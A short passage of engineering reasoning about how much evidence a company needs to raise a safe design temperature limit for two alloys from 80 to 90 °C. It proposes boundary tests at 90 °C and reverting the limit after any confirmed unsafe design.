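The company probably won't have the 299 confirmed designs between 80 and 90 °C needed to show that less than 1% are unsafe, so it has to rely mostly on engineering evidence. Both alloys keep most of their strength at 100 °C, which makes the change plausible. Testing the extremes of load and span at 90 °C for both alloys takes eight cases with ten runs each, or 80 runs. The reviewed cases then show whether real orders contain anything those tests left out.

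Narrowing the range should take much less evidence than widening it. One confirmed unsafe design at 87 °C is enough to return the limit to 80 °C the same day, while the engineers find out why the checks passed it.
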